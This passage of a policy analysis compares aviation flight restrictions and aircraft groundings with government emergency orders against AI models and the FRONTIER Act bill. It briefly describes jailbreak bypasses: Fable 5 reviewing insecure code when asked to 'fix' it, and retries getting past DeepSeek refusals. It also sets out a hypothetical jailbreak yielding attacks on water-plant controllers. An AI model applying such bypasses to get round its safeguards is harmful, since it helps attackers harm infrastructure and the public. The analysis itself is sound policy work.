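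News organisations, including The New York Times Company, wrote to the FAA's chief counsel on 28 January. *News Media Coalition Letter Challenges FAA's Expansive NOTAM* (Magill, 2026) reports that their lawyer, Charles Tobin, complained that the FAA had made no finding of a hazard and had not told journalists whom to contact. The second complaint was a little unfair, because the notice included a general FAA telephone number. Tobin also said that he knew of no journalist whom the restriction had stopped from using a drone, though it was then only two weeks old. The FAA replied that pilots should check its apps and website and should land quickly if they thought they were in violation. Neither the apps nor the website could show where the cars were, so checking them did not help pilots comply with this restriction.

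Robert Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis, challenged the restriction in the D.C. Circuit on 16 March. His lawyers at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that it was arbitrary, exceeded the FAA's statutory powers, violated the First Amendment when applied to newsgathering, and was too vague to satisfy due process. On 10 April, they asked the court for interim relief. They complained of a "flotilla of invisible, moving bubbles" (quoted in 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles*) and produced internal FAA messages. In one, an official wrote, "What we have is an ambiguous TFR." Another contained the admission that "any flight carries the risk of inadvertent violation".

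Five days later, the FAA replaced the notice with NOTAM 6/2824, which advises pilots to avoid flying "in proximity to" covered mobile assets but gives no distance. The FAA dropped the prohibition and the threats of prosecution, fines and revoked certificates. But it added the Justice Department to the list of protected agencies and kept a warning that the departments might take action against drones. The restriction became much less harsh but no clearer. As Savino objected, a pilot still cannot tell whether a protected vehicle is nearby.

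Savino suggests a service that would let approved pilots check in real time whether a flight would break a moving restriction. The FAA would not have to publish the vehicles' locations, although anyone who checked often enough could work them out.

Levine called the withdrawal "a big win", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Levine v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), but kept the case going. In September it was still pending, with no argument scheduled. The ACLU and its allies told the court that the FAA had issued the restriction based on a single email chain over two days, and that it could still penalise pilots for flights made between January and April. In *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction That Criminalized Recording*, Cope (2026) urged the judges to strike down the restriction even though the FAA had replaced it.

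Some trade reports also wrongly stated that the January notice had no end date. The end date, 29 October 2027, is in the code that closes each part of the text.

The FAA could have drawn a boundary that everyone could find, as it had in October 2025, when it closed 935 square miles of airspace over Chicago to civilian drones during federal operations there, according to DroneXL. But that closure also grounded pilots who were nowhere near a federal agent. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in June when it shut out its American customers to be sure of shutting out foreign ones. The cases differ because the government knew where its cars were and had a reason to keep that secret, whereas nobody had a list of Fable 5's foreign users. A checking service might have solved the FAA's problem, but it could not have solved Anthropic's because the information it needed did not exist.

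### Closing a place and grounding a product

Even with a perfect boundary, a TFR differs from the June order because it closes a place to aircraft of every make, while the order stopped one company's products everywhere and left rival models in service. The order more closely resembles an emergency airworthiness directive, which grounds or limits an aircraft type wherever it flies until a fault is fixed.

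The FAA issued an airworthiness directive for the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2018, nine days after a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the directive required airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual. The aircraft stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

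China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, using an emergency order of prohibition rather than another directive. Airlines worldwide had 387 of the aircraft. The FAA's order covered the 74 that belonged to US airlines and any flights by others in US territory, while foreign regulators grounded the rest. The FAA lifted its order twenty months later, on 18 November 2020, and issued a directive listing what airlines had to do to each aircraft before returning it to service, including installing new software, rerouting wiring and making a test flight. European regulators waited until January 2021 to lift their grounding, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

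The Airbus A320 family returned to service much faster. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down unexpectedly. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive. From the end of the next day, airlines could not carry passengers on an affected aircraft until they had replaced or modified the computer. About 6,000 aircraft needed the work, more than half of the A320-family fleet. Most went back to an earlier version of the software, which took two or three hours. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting.

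The A320 returned to service within days because Airbus had a safe older version of the software ready, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Boeing had to design a repair and convince regulators that it worked. EASA's directive covered only A320-family aircraft with a particular computer running particular software, so other A320s could keep flying. Airlines can apply such a narrow rule because they record every part by number. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator restrict an AI model in the same way, for example by banning anyone from running Fable 5 without a named classifier.

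The comparison with grounded aircraft does not extend to the type of hazard. The MAX and the A320 malfunctioned, and the people on board were in the most danger, so airlines and passengers wanted the fault repaired as much as the regulator did. Officials feared Fable 5 because it might do exactly what a user asked, and the users they most wanted to stop would look for ways to keep using it.

Grounding an aircraft type works even when passengers switch to another type, because the other type does not have the fault. An order restricting one AI model can fail to protect the public if users switch to another model that poses the same danger. Regulators can find every aircraft through its registration, but nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights are public. A hosted model is easier to fix than an aircraft type because its provider can change it once for most users, whereas airlines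 had to change 6,000 aircraft separately.

If several models share a dangerous ability, the regulator needs something more like a TFR, a restriction on the ability itself that applies to every model. Under the FRONTIER Act, each emergency order must identify the developer and the model or models it covers, so the Secretary would probably have to issue a separate order to each developer. This would take longer, but the Secretary would have to consider whether each model had the ability, and companies whose models lacked it would not be restricted.

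### Modified and derived models

If a regulator restricts one version of a product, its maker may release another to avoid the restriction. The FAA's general rules on airworthiness directives address this by applying a directive to every aircraft it identifies, even if the owner has since modified the part in question. An owner who thinks the modification has removed the danger must ask the FAA to approve it as an alternative way to comply.

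The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause for models. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, an emergency order would extend to any model that someone makes by modifying the weights of the one named in it. The bill's examples are:

- fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are kinds of further training;
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware;
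- pruning, which removes parts of the model;
- merging the model with another one.

The clause covers "any model" produced in these ways, so a developer apparently could not escape an order by shrinking the model.

Applying the order to modified models is a sound way to prevent evasion, but it could also restrict a model that has been repaired. If a developer removes a dangerous ability by further training, the resulting model remains under the order until the Secretary lifts or narrows it. The Secretary could avoid this problem by restricting the model only while a specified safeguard is missing. Such an order would have suited Anthropic's repair in June well, because the new classifier worked alongside Fable 5 and did not require changes to its weights.

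A second clause extends the order to derived models, which are models developed after the developer receives the order and trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This is presumably meant to stop a developer from teaching the same abilities to a new model with a different name.

This clause could cover much more than that, because developers often use one model to write training material for the next. An order against a single model might cover a whole later generation, including models that never acquired the dangerous ability. The bill does not define "substantial". A developer could record how much of its training data came directly from the restricted model, but it would have trouble accounting for text that users had copied onto the public web.

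The clause may also miss the copies that officials worry about most. Suppose a foreign laboratory had questioned Fable 5 through thousands of false accounts and trained its own model on the answers. That model would count as a derived model only if the laboratory developed it after the order. Even then, the order would not bind the laboratory, because it would cover only Fable 5's developer, the developer's affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them.

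The wording may change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December Representative Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, and that Obernolte, who had led the original with her, was not formally on the new bill.

### Exceptions for approved users

Relief aircraft may enter a disaster TFR because of the work they are doing, whoever owns them. For journalists who want to fly over an accident site closed to sightseers, the FAA requires a flight plan that gives the aircraft's identification, type, colour and radio frequencies, its entry and exit times, the name of the news organisation and the purpose of the flight. Anyone with a copy of the plan can check whether the aircraft overhead matches it.

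A provider cannot check a user against a description in this way, so in practice it needs a list. Commerce used one for the partial return of Mythos 5 in June. A list of institutions is workable because each one has a contract, known accounts and staff who can answer for misuse. But the provider still has to notice when an employee shares a password or someone steals an API key. As a condition of access, an approved organisation could file something like the journalists' flight plan, naming the accounts it will use, the work it will do and its start and end dates. The provider could then suspend any account whose activity did not match.

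An order should also name who controls the list. A single controller who answered applications quickly might have prevented the earlier dispute over the organisations that Anthropic added to the government's list for Mythos.

Some emergency users don't have time to get approval in advance. Under the January drone restriction, the FAA recommended that pilots on firefighting, rescue or police missions coordinate beforehand with the department whose vehicles they might meet. According to DroneXL, police in Glendale can have a drone over an emergency in 90 seconds, which leaves no time to call several federal departments. A hospital that relies on a model during an emergency would have the same problem if it had to apply for an exception after the restriction began.

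The order therefore needs some exceptions from the start. EASA let airlines fly an affected A320 without passengers for up to three flights to reach a place where mechanics could modify it. Similarly, the people who will repair and test a model need access to it. The June order at first shut those people out if they were foreign. Customers whose work protects lives also have a strong claim to an exception if they have no fallback. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary make all these exceptions, because an order may apply to particular categories of people, but it would not require any.

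### A fourteen-day notice for one capability

In a hypothetical case, researchers publish a jailbreak that gets a hosted model, Model A, to write working attacks on the controllers that operate pumps and valves in water plants. No weaker model can write such attacks. The developer can block the whole subject within hours, but needs about ten days to train and test a classifier that stops the jailbreak itself. In this example, Congress has also enacted the FRONTIER Act.

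The table sets an order for this case beside the FAA's sample notice for a fire near Missoula.

| Field | TFR notice for the Missoula fire | Invented notice for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Aircraft in airspace under Salt Lake centre, near Missoula, Montana | Model A, version 3, and any model made by modifying it |
| Legal basis | 14 CFR 91.137(a)(2) | Provisional order under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act |
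| Reason | To provide a safe environment for firefighting aircraft | A public jailbreak produces working attacks on water-plant controllers |
| Boundary | 3 nautical miles around a stated latitude and longitude | Requests to write, complete or improve code that exploits a flaw in an industrial controller |
| Limits | From the surface to 10,000 feet | Ordinary controller programming and general explanations of past attacks stay available |
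| Test of the boundary | None needed | The filter must stop at least 95% of the government's test requests and at most 0.1% of ordinary coding requests |
| Users and regions | All pilots, apart from the exceptions | All users in all countries, apart from the exceptions |
| Channels | Not applicable | The developer's app and API, and all cloud resellers |
| Exceptions | Relief aircraft and other flights that the rule admits; contact the Missoula dispatch office | The developer's repair staff, government testers, and listed water utilities and controller manufacturers; contact a 24-hour duty officer |
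| Coordination | Salt Lake centre, with a telephone number | Named officials at Commerce and the developer, with telephone numbers |
| Start | A stated date and time | 14:00 UTC on 1 March; the developer has six hours to comply and must stop any job that falls within the boundary |
| End | A stated date and time | 14:00 UTC on 15 March |
| Repair required | None | A classifier that stops the published jailbreak without blocking the whole subject |

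The notice for Model A leaves out nationality and location, since the developer could not determine a user's nationality and an attacker could disguise their location. It defines the restriction almost entirely by capability, which is harder to apply than the FAA's boundary. A pilot 3.1 nautical miles from the fire is clearly outside the circle, but a user who asks Model A why a controller crashes when it receives a long message may be a maintenance engineer or an attacker, and the same answer would help both. The order can't remove that ambiguity, so the notice needs a row that the FAA's does not, containing a shared set of test requests. The government and the developer can use these to measure whether they classify requests in roughly the same way.

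In an emergency, officials might not give the error rates in that row enough attention. Suppose users send Model A a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them seek attacks on controllers. A filter that just meets the standard will stop 95 of the 100. It will also stop 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 harmless requests a day. If officials had allowed an error rate of 1%, which sounds strict, the filter could have stopped about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Both figures are far below the million requests that a full shutdown would stop.

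Five dangerous requests a day would still get through. That might be acceptable if they could only cause a nuisance, but one successful attack could cut off a city's water. If officials found five too many, they could widen the restriction to cover all code for industrial controllers, which a filter can recognise more easily than an attack. Engineers at water plants not on the list would then lose the model's help with that code for a fortnight.

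## Telling everyone the restriction binds

Many people affected by a restriction on a widely used model have never dealt with the company that runs it and, unlike pilots, do not routinely check for notices.

### How pilots learn of a restriction

An airport manager, a control centre or another approved originator enters each notice into a central database, the NOTAM Service, in a fixed format. The US NOTAM Office monitors the database around the clock and has the final say on format. The database automatically rejects domestic notices longer than 20 lines. Under the FAA's order, the originator is responsible for the accuracy of a notice and for cancelling it. Managers must also review their facilities' notices every quarter, partly to clear out old ones.

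When a TFR directly affects an airport, the flight service stations that brief pilots can attach a "pointer" notice to that airport. The pointer gives the number of the full notice, so a pilot who looks up only the airport will still come across the restriction.

14 CFR 91.103 makes the pilot in command responsible for checking for notices, so not having read one is a poor excuse for flying into a TFR.

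### Notices that pilots overlook

A pilot can receive a notice and still miss what matters in it. On the night of 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 was approaching San Francisco, where the airport had closed one of two parallel runways. The crew mistook a taxiway for the open runway. Four airliners were waiting there to take off, and the A320 came down to 60 feet (about 18 metres) above the ground and passed over the first before climbing away (Shahidi 2019, *Cleaning up the ‘Garbage’*).

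The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, traced the mistake to the crew's "ineffective review" of the notices, which left them unaware of the closure. But the board also found the information from the FAA and the airline confusing and ineffective, and cited fatigue as a contributing factor (AVweb's *NTSB Finds Lessons In Near-Disaster At SFO*). The closure was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing package. The crew missed it there and again in a text message sent to the cockpit before landing. Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, called the briefing system "archaic and poorly designed" in *Concurring Statement*.

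The FAA's remedy at San Francisco was to stop visual approaches at night whenever the adjacent parallel runway is closed. This protects even a crew that has missed the notice.

The volume of notices makes such mistakes more likely. The FAA issues more than 4 million a year, or about 11,000 a day, and any one flight needs only a few of them. The agency's new database lets users search, filter and sort notices but does not rank them by importance. According to the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*, the agency leaves ranking to users and expects private software companies to help.

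In July 2026, the flight-planning app ForeFlight announced plain-language translations of notices, which it shows beside the coded originals (Ryan, 2026, *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*). Keeping the original is sensible, because a fluent summary that leaves out an altitude limit could be more dangerous than a text that is hard to read. Since 30 September 2026, the FAA has also put the affected airspace and the exceptions first in some temporary flight restriction (TFR) notices that must cite extra legal authority.

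### When the notice system fails

In January 2023, a corrupted file in the old database brought down the notice service. The FAA halted departures across the country for about 90 minutes, the first nationwide ground stop since 2001, according to AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul* and *NOTAM System Changeover Expected April 18*. The hazards had not changed that morning, but pilots had no reliable way to find out about new ones.

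The FAA was replacing two old systems with one cloud-based service, which some 12,000 users had to adopt. It shut down the first system in April 2026 and planned to retire the second later that year, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026). The agency described this as more than a year ahead of schedule, based on an earlier estimate of late 2027. But it missed a more recent target of late spring 2026, which FlightGlobal had reported. Notices kept their existing format through the April changeover, and the FAA will move to the international format later.

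A new database doesn't protect the FAA from failures elsewhere. In November 2026, a second nationwide ground stop lasted about five hours. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a crash.

### One request through the supply chain

A TFR keeps aircraft out only if pilots know about it. The provider of a hosted model can enforce a restriction without telling its users, but customers still need to know why their software has stopped working and what to use instead. Companies that run the model on their own servers need to know that they must stop.

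Suppose a paralegal in Leeds asks a contract-checking program to compare two leases. The program's maker sends the request to a routing service, which picks a model for each job by price and speed. The router chooses Model B and passes the request to a cloud company that runs it under contract with its developer. The Commerce Department then orders the developer to suspend Model B everywhere. The table shows how word of the order might spread if nobody publishes a notice.

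| Who | How they find out | What they are likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Commerce serves the order | Which model to suspend, by when and on what legal basis |
| Cloud company | The developer calls or writes, perhaps within the hour | That it must stop running the model |
| Routing service | The cloud company emails its customers, or requests start to fail | That Model B no longer answers, but perhaps not why |
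| Maker of the contract program | Its engineers see errors, read the news or hear from customers | Whatever the router or the press has reported |
| Paralegal | The program shows an error message, or nothing at all | That something is wrong, or nothing |

The paralegal may be worse off without an error message. If the router switches to a weaker model, the program will still compare the leases, but it may miss a clause that Model B would have caught, and neither the paralegal nor the program's maker will know to check.

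Automated agents add a further difficulty because often nobody is watching them. An agent converting a company's records overnight might repeat a failed request for hours, skip the affected records or switch to another model. A person may not find out until they read the log file in the morning.

Users in London had lost access to Fable 5 by about 3 am on a Saturday in June. Most offices there would have had until Monday to adjust, but any agents running over the weekend would have been affected right away.

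Greenberg Traurig gave companies a long list of places to look for the two models. It included:

- internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems that called Anthropic's API;
- autonomous agents, and any system that routed prompts, code or other data to a model;
- model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, in test systems as well as live ones;
- outside suppliers and secondary platforms that might still be sending requests to a suspended model.

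The firm pointed out that some systems automatically adopt a developer's latest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. It advised companies to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. It also advised them to check the substitute, before switching, against their own policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules, testing procedures and any industry regulations. These checks could take a bank or a hospital longer than a weekend.

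The June shutdown was a mild test of all this. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester, argued that most large companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products because the model was only days old. A suspension after a year of use would affect far more software. Forrester advised companies to list every workflow that depends on a single named model, test fallbacks in advance and ask suppliers how they will announce a change of model. It also recommended requesting an inventory of the AI models in each product, like the lists of software components that security teams already use.

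These are sound precautions, but each customer would have to trace the same chain separately. A small firm may have no engineer who can do it, and its supplier may not know which model a router chose.

### What a public notice for models would need

A public register could spare customers much of this work. When a model came under a restriction, the register would carry one notice that people and software could both read. Each notice would need six items:

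- **A stable identifier for each model version.** Developers and resellers may use different names for the same model, and an alias such as "latest" can refer to a new version overnight. The identifier should be the same in every channel, and the notice should list the known aliases.
- **A machine-readable status,** such as available, restricted or suspended. A router that receives only a "not found" error cannot distinguish a legal order from a spelling mistake. The web already has a standard code, 451, for material that a server withholds because of a legal demand.
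- **A start time,** with a time zone, so that companies can stop or finish running jobs and work out later which results came from which model.
- **An expected review date.** Officials may not know when a restriction will end, but a firm that knows they will look at it again in five days can decide whether to wait or rebuild its product.
- **A named fallback,** with its main differences from the restricted model. Customers would still have to check that it suited their work.
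- **A contact** who answers at any hour and can deal with mistakes and requests for exceptions.

Software could match such notices to users better than aviation briefings do. A pilot has to pick out the relevant items from a long list, whereas a program that calls version 3 of a model can retrieve only the notices about version 3. The register's operator should leave out brief outages and routine retirements of old models, which developers can announce elsewhere, because engineers may learn to ignore a register cluttered with them.

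Someone would also have to decide what programs should do when the register is unavailable. If every program had to confirm a model's status before each request, one corrupted file could stop thousands of products, much as one stopped flight departures in 2023. Programs that use hosted models could safely keep running, because the provider would still block a suspended model. A company running its own copy has no provider to block it, so it should keep the latest notices on its own machines and have another way to hear about new ones.

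The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide some of the information needed to notify everyone bound by a restriction. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries in a machine-readable format. Large developers would have to give Commerce a primary, secondary and tertiary contact, but Commerce would omit the contact details from the list it publishes.

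The bill would not require prompt public notice of a restriction. An emergency order takes effect when the Secretary of Commerce serves it on the developer. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, so for up to 45 days customers would depend on the developer or the press to learn of a restriction. If an order like the one in June were rescinded after eighteen days, the first notice the Secretary had to publish would be the one announcing its end. If it lapsed, the Secretary would not have to publish anything.

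This gap could also weaken the order. The bill binds outside companies only if they have "actual notice" of the order, so a cloud company that has not heard about it could probably keep running the model. A published notice would make ignorance less likely but would not prove that a particular company had read it. The register could therefore send notices directly to resellers and record each one's acknowledgement, so that everyone knew when the duty to stop began.

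### Whether to publish the reason

Officials might accept a public notice but want to omit the reason, since explaining why a model is dangerous could show attackers how to misuse it. Fire agencies don't face this risk when they name a fire. The rule on disaster TFRs requires the FAA to specify the hazard, and the reason helps pilots work out whether an exception covers them. Notices of other TFRs can give less detail, since *Transmitting FDC NOTAM Data*, the FAA's instructions on the text of such notices, lists the reason as an item to include "when needed".

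Export letters are much less public. Commerce does not normally publish an is-informed letter, although the recipient may reveal it. Nvidia, for example, told investors in August 2022 about new licence requirements for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China. Forrester warns that a supplier may be legally barred from notifying its customers, but in June Anthropic announced the order within hours.

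Secrecy protected very little in that case. Anthropic outlined the bypass the same night, and Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, supplied more detail. According to Forrester, she said Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The bypass took several manual steps.

Nobody could use that information against Fable 5 while the model was offline, so suspending a hosted model completely weakens the case for secrecy, at least until the model returns. The case is stronger when a restriction is partial, because attackers can keep testing the filter. It is also stronger when other models have the same weakness or people have copies of the weights.

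Security researchers have long had to decide how much to reveal about a flaw before it is fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If a fix arrives in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Since July 2025, the team has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, naming the product and the deadline without describing the flaw.

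A notice for a model could likewise name the type of harm immediately and hold back the technique. A water company that read "produces working attacks on water-plant controllers" would know what to prepare for, but nobody would learn the prompt. Attackers would also learn that the ability exists, so they might look for it in other models. That risk seems worth accepting in most cases, because other developers need the same information to check their own models. If the jailbreak is already public, hiding it mainly prevents defenders from learning about it.

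The comparison between jailbreaks and software flaws is weaker once a fix is ready. A patch usually closes a flaw for everyone who installs it, so publishing the details afterwards does limited harm. But a new classifier may stop one wording of a jailbreak and miss a close variant, so a developer could reasonably ask to withhold the exact wording for longer than 90 days, as long as independent testers could see it in the meantime.

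The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary remove material from a published order to protect trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security. The Secretary would have to describe the type of material removed and justify removing it. This is better than an export letter, which gives the public no explanation, but the grounds are broad enough that the Secretary could remove almost any explanation of a jailbreak.

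The bill has a stronger check on redactions in the reports that independent verifiers write about the largest developers. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a developer has removed too much from the public version, the Under Secretary for AI Security must review the redactions within 30 days. Congress could apply the same procedure to emergency orders, with a much shorter deadline and a reviewer who does not report to the Secretary. It could also forbid the Secretary to redact the type of harm, which is the information customers and rival developers need most.

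## Enforcing a restriction on software reachable from anywhere

Somebody usually notices a pilot who flies into a TFR. Controllers can see most aircraft on radar. Firefighting crews over a wildfire also watch for intruders, because they may have to stop dropping water until the airspace is clear. Around the president, military fighters can intercept an aircraft that does not answer the radio, and they may release flares to get the pilot's attention before escorting the aircraft out. The FAA can fine or suspend violators, and anyone who knowingly violates national defence airspace, the category used for the most serious security closures, can go to prison for up to a year.

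Drones have made airspace closures harder to enforce because they barely show up on radar, and their operators may be a mile away with no aviation career to lose. On 9 January 2025, a drone inside the temporary flight restriction over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles hit a water-scooping aircraft and made a hole in its wing. Investigators traced the drone's operator, who pleaded guilty to a federal offence, but by then the fire service had been without the aircraft for several days when it badly needed it.

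Aviation enforcement relies mostly on deterrence. Pilots are physically able to enter closed airspace, but they stay out because they expect to be caught. The provider of a hosted model can instead cut users off, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

Dangerous help from a model is hard to contain because people can get it through the provider's own service, a cloud company that resells the model, a connection that appears to come from another country, or a copy of an open-weight model.

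### The provider's own service

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued after the June order that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track exported equipment by serial number, inspect the building where a customer stores it and visit later to see how the customer is using it. They can't do the same for a cloud service because it has no inventory or customer site to inspect.

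Sorting users by nationality is difficult, but a provider can easily cut everyone off at its servers. The R Street Institute pointed out that even a perfect nationality check would have left a gap, because an American customer could have forwarded Fable 5's answers to anyone.

The provider also can't take back answers it has already given. If an attacker obtains working attack code on Thursday and the provider shuts the model down on Friday, the attacker still has the code. A rival developer that has been collecting answers to train its own model also keeps them. Airspace closures don't have this problem, because a pilot who leaves a closed area takes nothing dangerous away. The provider can still search its logs for what it gave out and warn the makers of the affected software, which may be more useful than the shutdown.

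Enforcement depends on the provider keeping sole control of the model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the provider's servers, and no order to the provider will affect the stolen copy.

### Cloud companies and other resellers

A few very large cloud companies resell most of the leading models. A regulator can send the order to each of them and check compliance by running a test request through each service. These companies also have a lot to lose from defying a government that is often one of their biggest customers.

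Enforcement gets harder further down the supply chain. Cloud customers build the model into their own products, and some resellers sell access to people in countries that the developer does not serve. Hundreds of users may look like one busy account to the developer. The reseller may know who they are, but could be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. This is a serious problem when a restriction leaves some customers connected, since any of them could pass access on. It does not arise in a complete shutdown, because every reseller loses the model when the companies running it switch it off.

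A contract can require a cloud company to delete its copy of the weights and confirm the deletion. Proving that no backup survives is much harder, so a regulator would largely have to take the company's word for it.

### Blocks at a national border

A government that wants to restrict a foreign provider can order the provider to refuse connections from its territory, ask app stores to remove the app, or make internet companies block the site. Governments have tried each of these with chatbots, and users have found ways around them.

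At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority became the first Western regulator to stop ChatGPT from operating in its country, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI complied by refusing connections from Italian internet addresses. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

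In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study what happens when a country suddenly loses a popular AI tool. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their difference-in-differences design measured how much Italian programmers' output changed beyond any change in the other two countries over the same days. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

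That figure makes the ban's effect sound more dramatic than the evidence supports. It covers only releases, which are finished versions of software published for others to install. On an average day, only 2.4% of the programmers in the relevant group published a release, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. The share fell only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

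Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which tracked over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed fewer reports of bugs and other problems, but this result was only weakly significant, and weaker still once the economists corrected for having tested many outcomes.

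One explanation is that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they couldn't spot. Another, which Kreitmeir and Raschky could not rule out, is that it was distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards, so economists disagree even about the direction of the effect.

Users began circumventing the ban almost at once. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by roughly 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not say how many people regained access to ChatGPT.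 If many did, both studies of programmers' output underestimate the effect of a ban that no one could evade.

The experiment took place when ChatGPT was four months old, and GitHub's own coding assistant stayed available throughout. The economists also measured experience by the age of a GitHub account and saw only public projects. A sudden national ban today would hit companies that have built their products and working methods around AI, so the small effects of 2023 are a poor guide to the disruption it would cause. The rush to VPNs probably gives a better idea of how people would respond.

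In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best model, and anyone in Italy could download them or use a copy hosted by another company. This hardly mattered to the authority, which was worried about personal data going to China, because a copy running on a computer in Milan sends nothing there. If the aim had been to keep people away from the model's abilities, the order would have achieved very little.

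A year later, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made it produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia acted on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia the next day. Users in Malaysia soon reported that they could still reach Grok. Users in other countries could also still generate images of Malaysian and Indonesian women and post them online.

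Yet both governments obtained assurances about new safeguards before restoring access, Malaysia later in January and Indonesia at the start of February. OpenAI had likewise made changes to get back into Italy. Even a block that some users evade can give a government bargaining power over a company that wants the country's customers, but it is much less useful against a company that denies doing business there or a determined user who needs only one successful connection.

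### Weights that are already public

No government or company can recall an open-weight model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards for everyone, control who has access, or withdraw it. Users can also undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

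The same permanence benefits ordinary users. AISI's researchers note that an open-weight model gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. The June order would not have affected a hospital running its own copy.

Several organisations could still make a dangerous open-weight model less convenient to use. The developer and the sites that host downloads could remove the files, which would stop newcomers who did not know where else to look. Cloud companies that offer the model as a service could drop it. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse customers who wanted to run it, if they could tell. This last measure would have some effect at first, because the largest models need expensive hardware that few people own, but the effect would not last. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate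 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* argues that a power to switch models off works fully only on hosted models, so any requirement to test an open-weight model should apply before its developer releases it. The United States has no such requirement. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. Even a strict American rule would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

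The table sets out who can act on each route.

| Route | Who can act | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider, within hours | Answers that users have already received |
| Cloud resale | The cloud companies; the developer, through its contracts | Access that a customer has already passed on, and what people did with it |
| Users who appear to be elsewhere | The provider, app stores and internet companies, all imperfectly | Anything users obtained through a connection that got past the block |
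| Open weights | Download sites, cloud hosts and firms that rent out computing power, at the margins | The release itself |

### When blocked users switch

Whether a restriction prevents much harm depends on what blocked users do next. To express this as a formula, let c be the share of dangerous use that the restriction reaches, s the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute, and r the substitute's capability relative to the restricted model, so r = 1 means the substitute is equally useful to an attacker.

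Call the total harm without any restriction 1. The part that the restriction misses, 1 − c, continues as before. Of the part it reaches, a share s carries on with the substitute and does r times as much harm, which adds c·s·r. Subtracting both from 1 gives:

**share of harm prevented = c(1 − s·r)**

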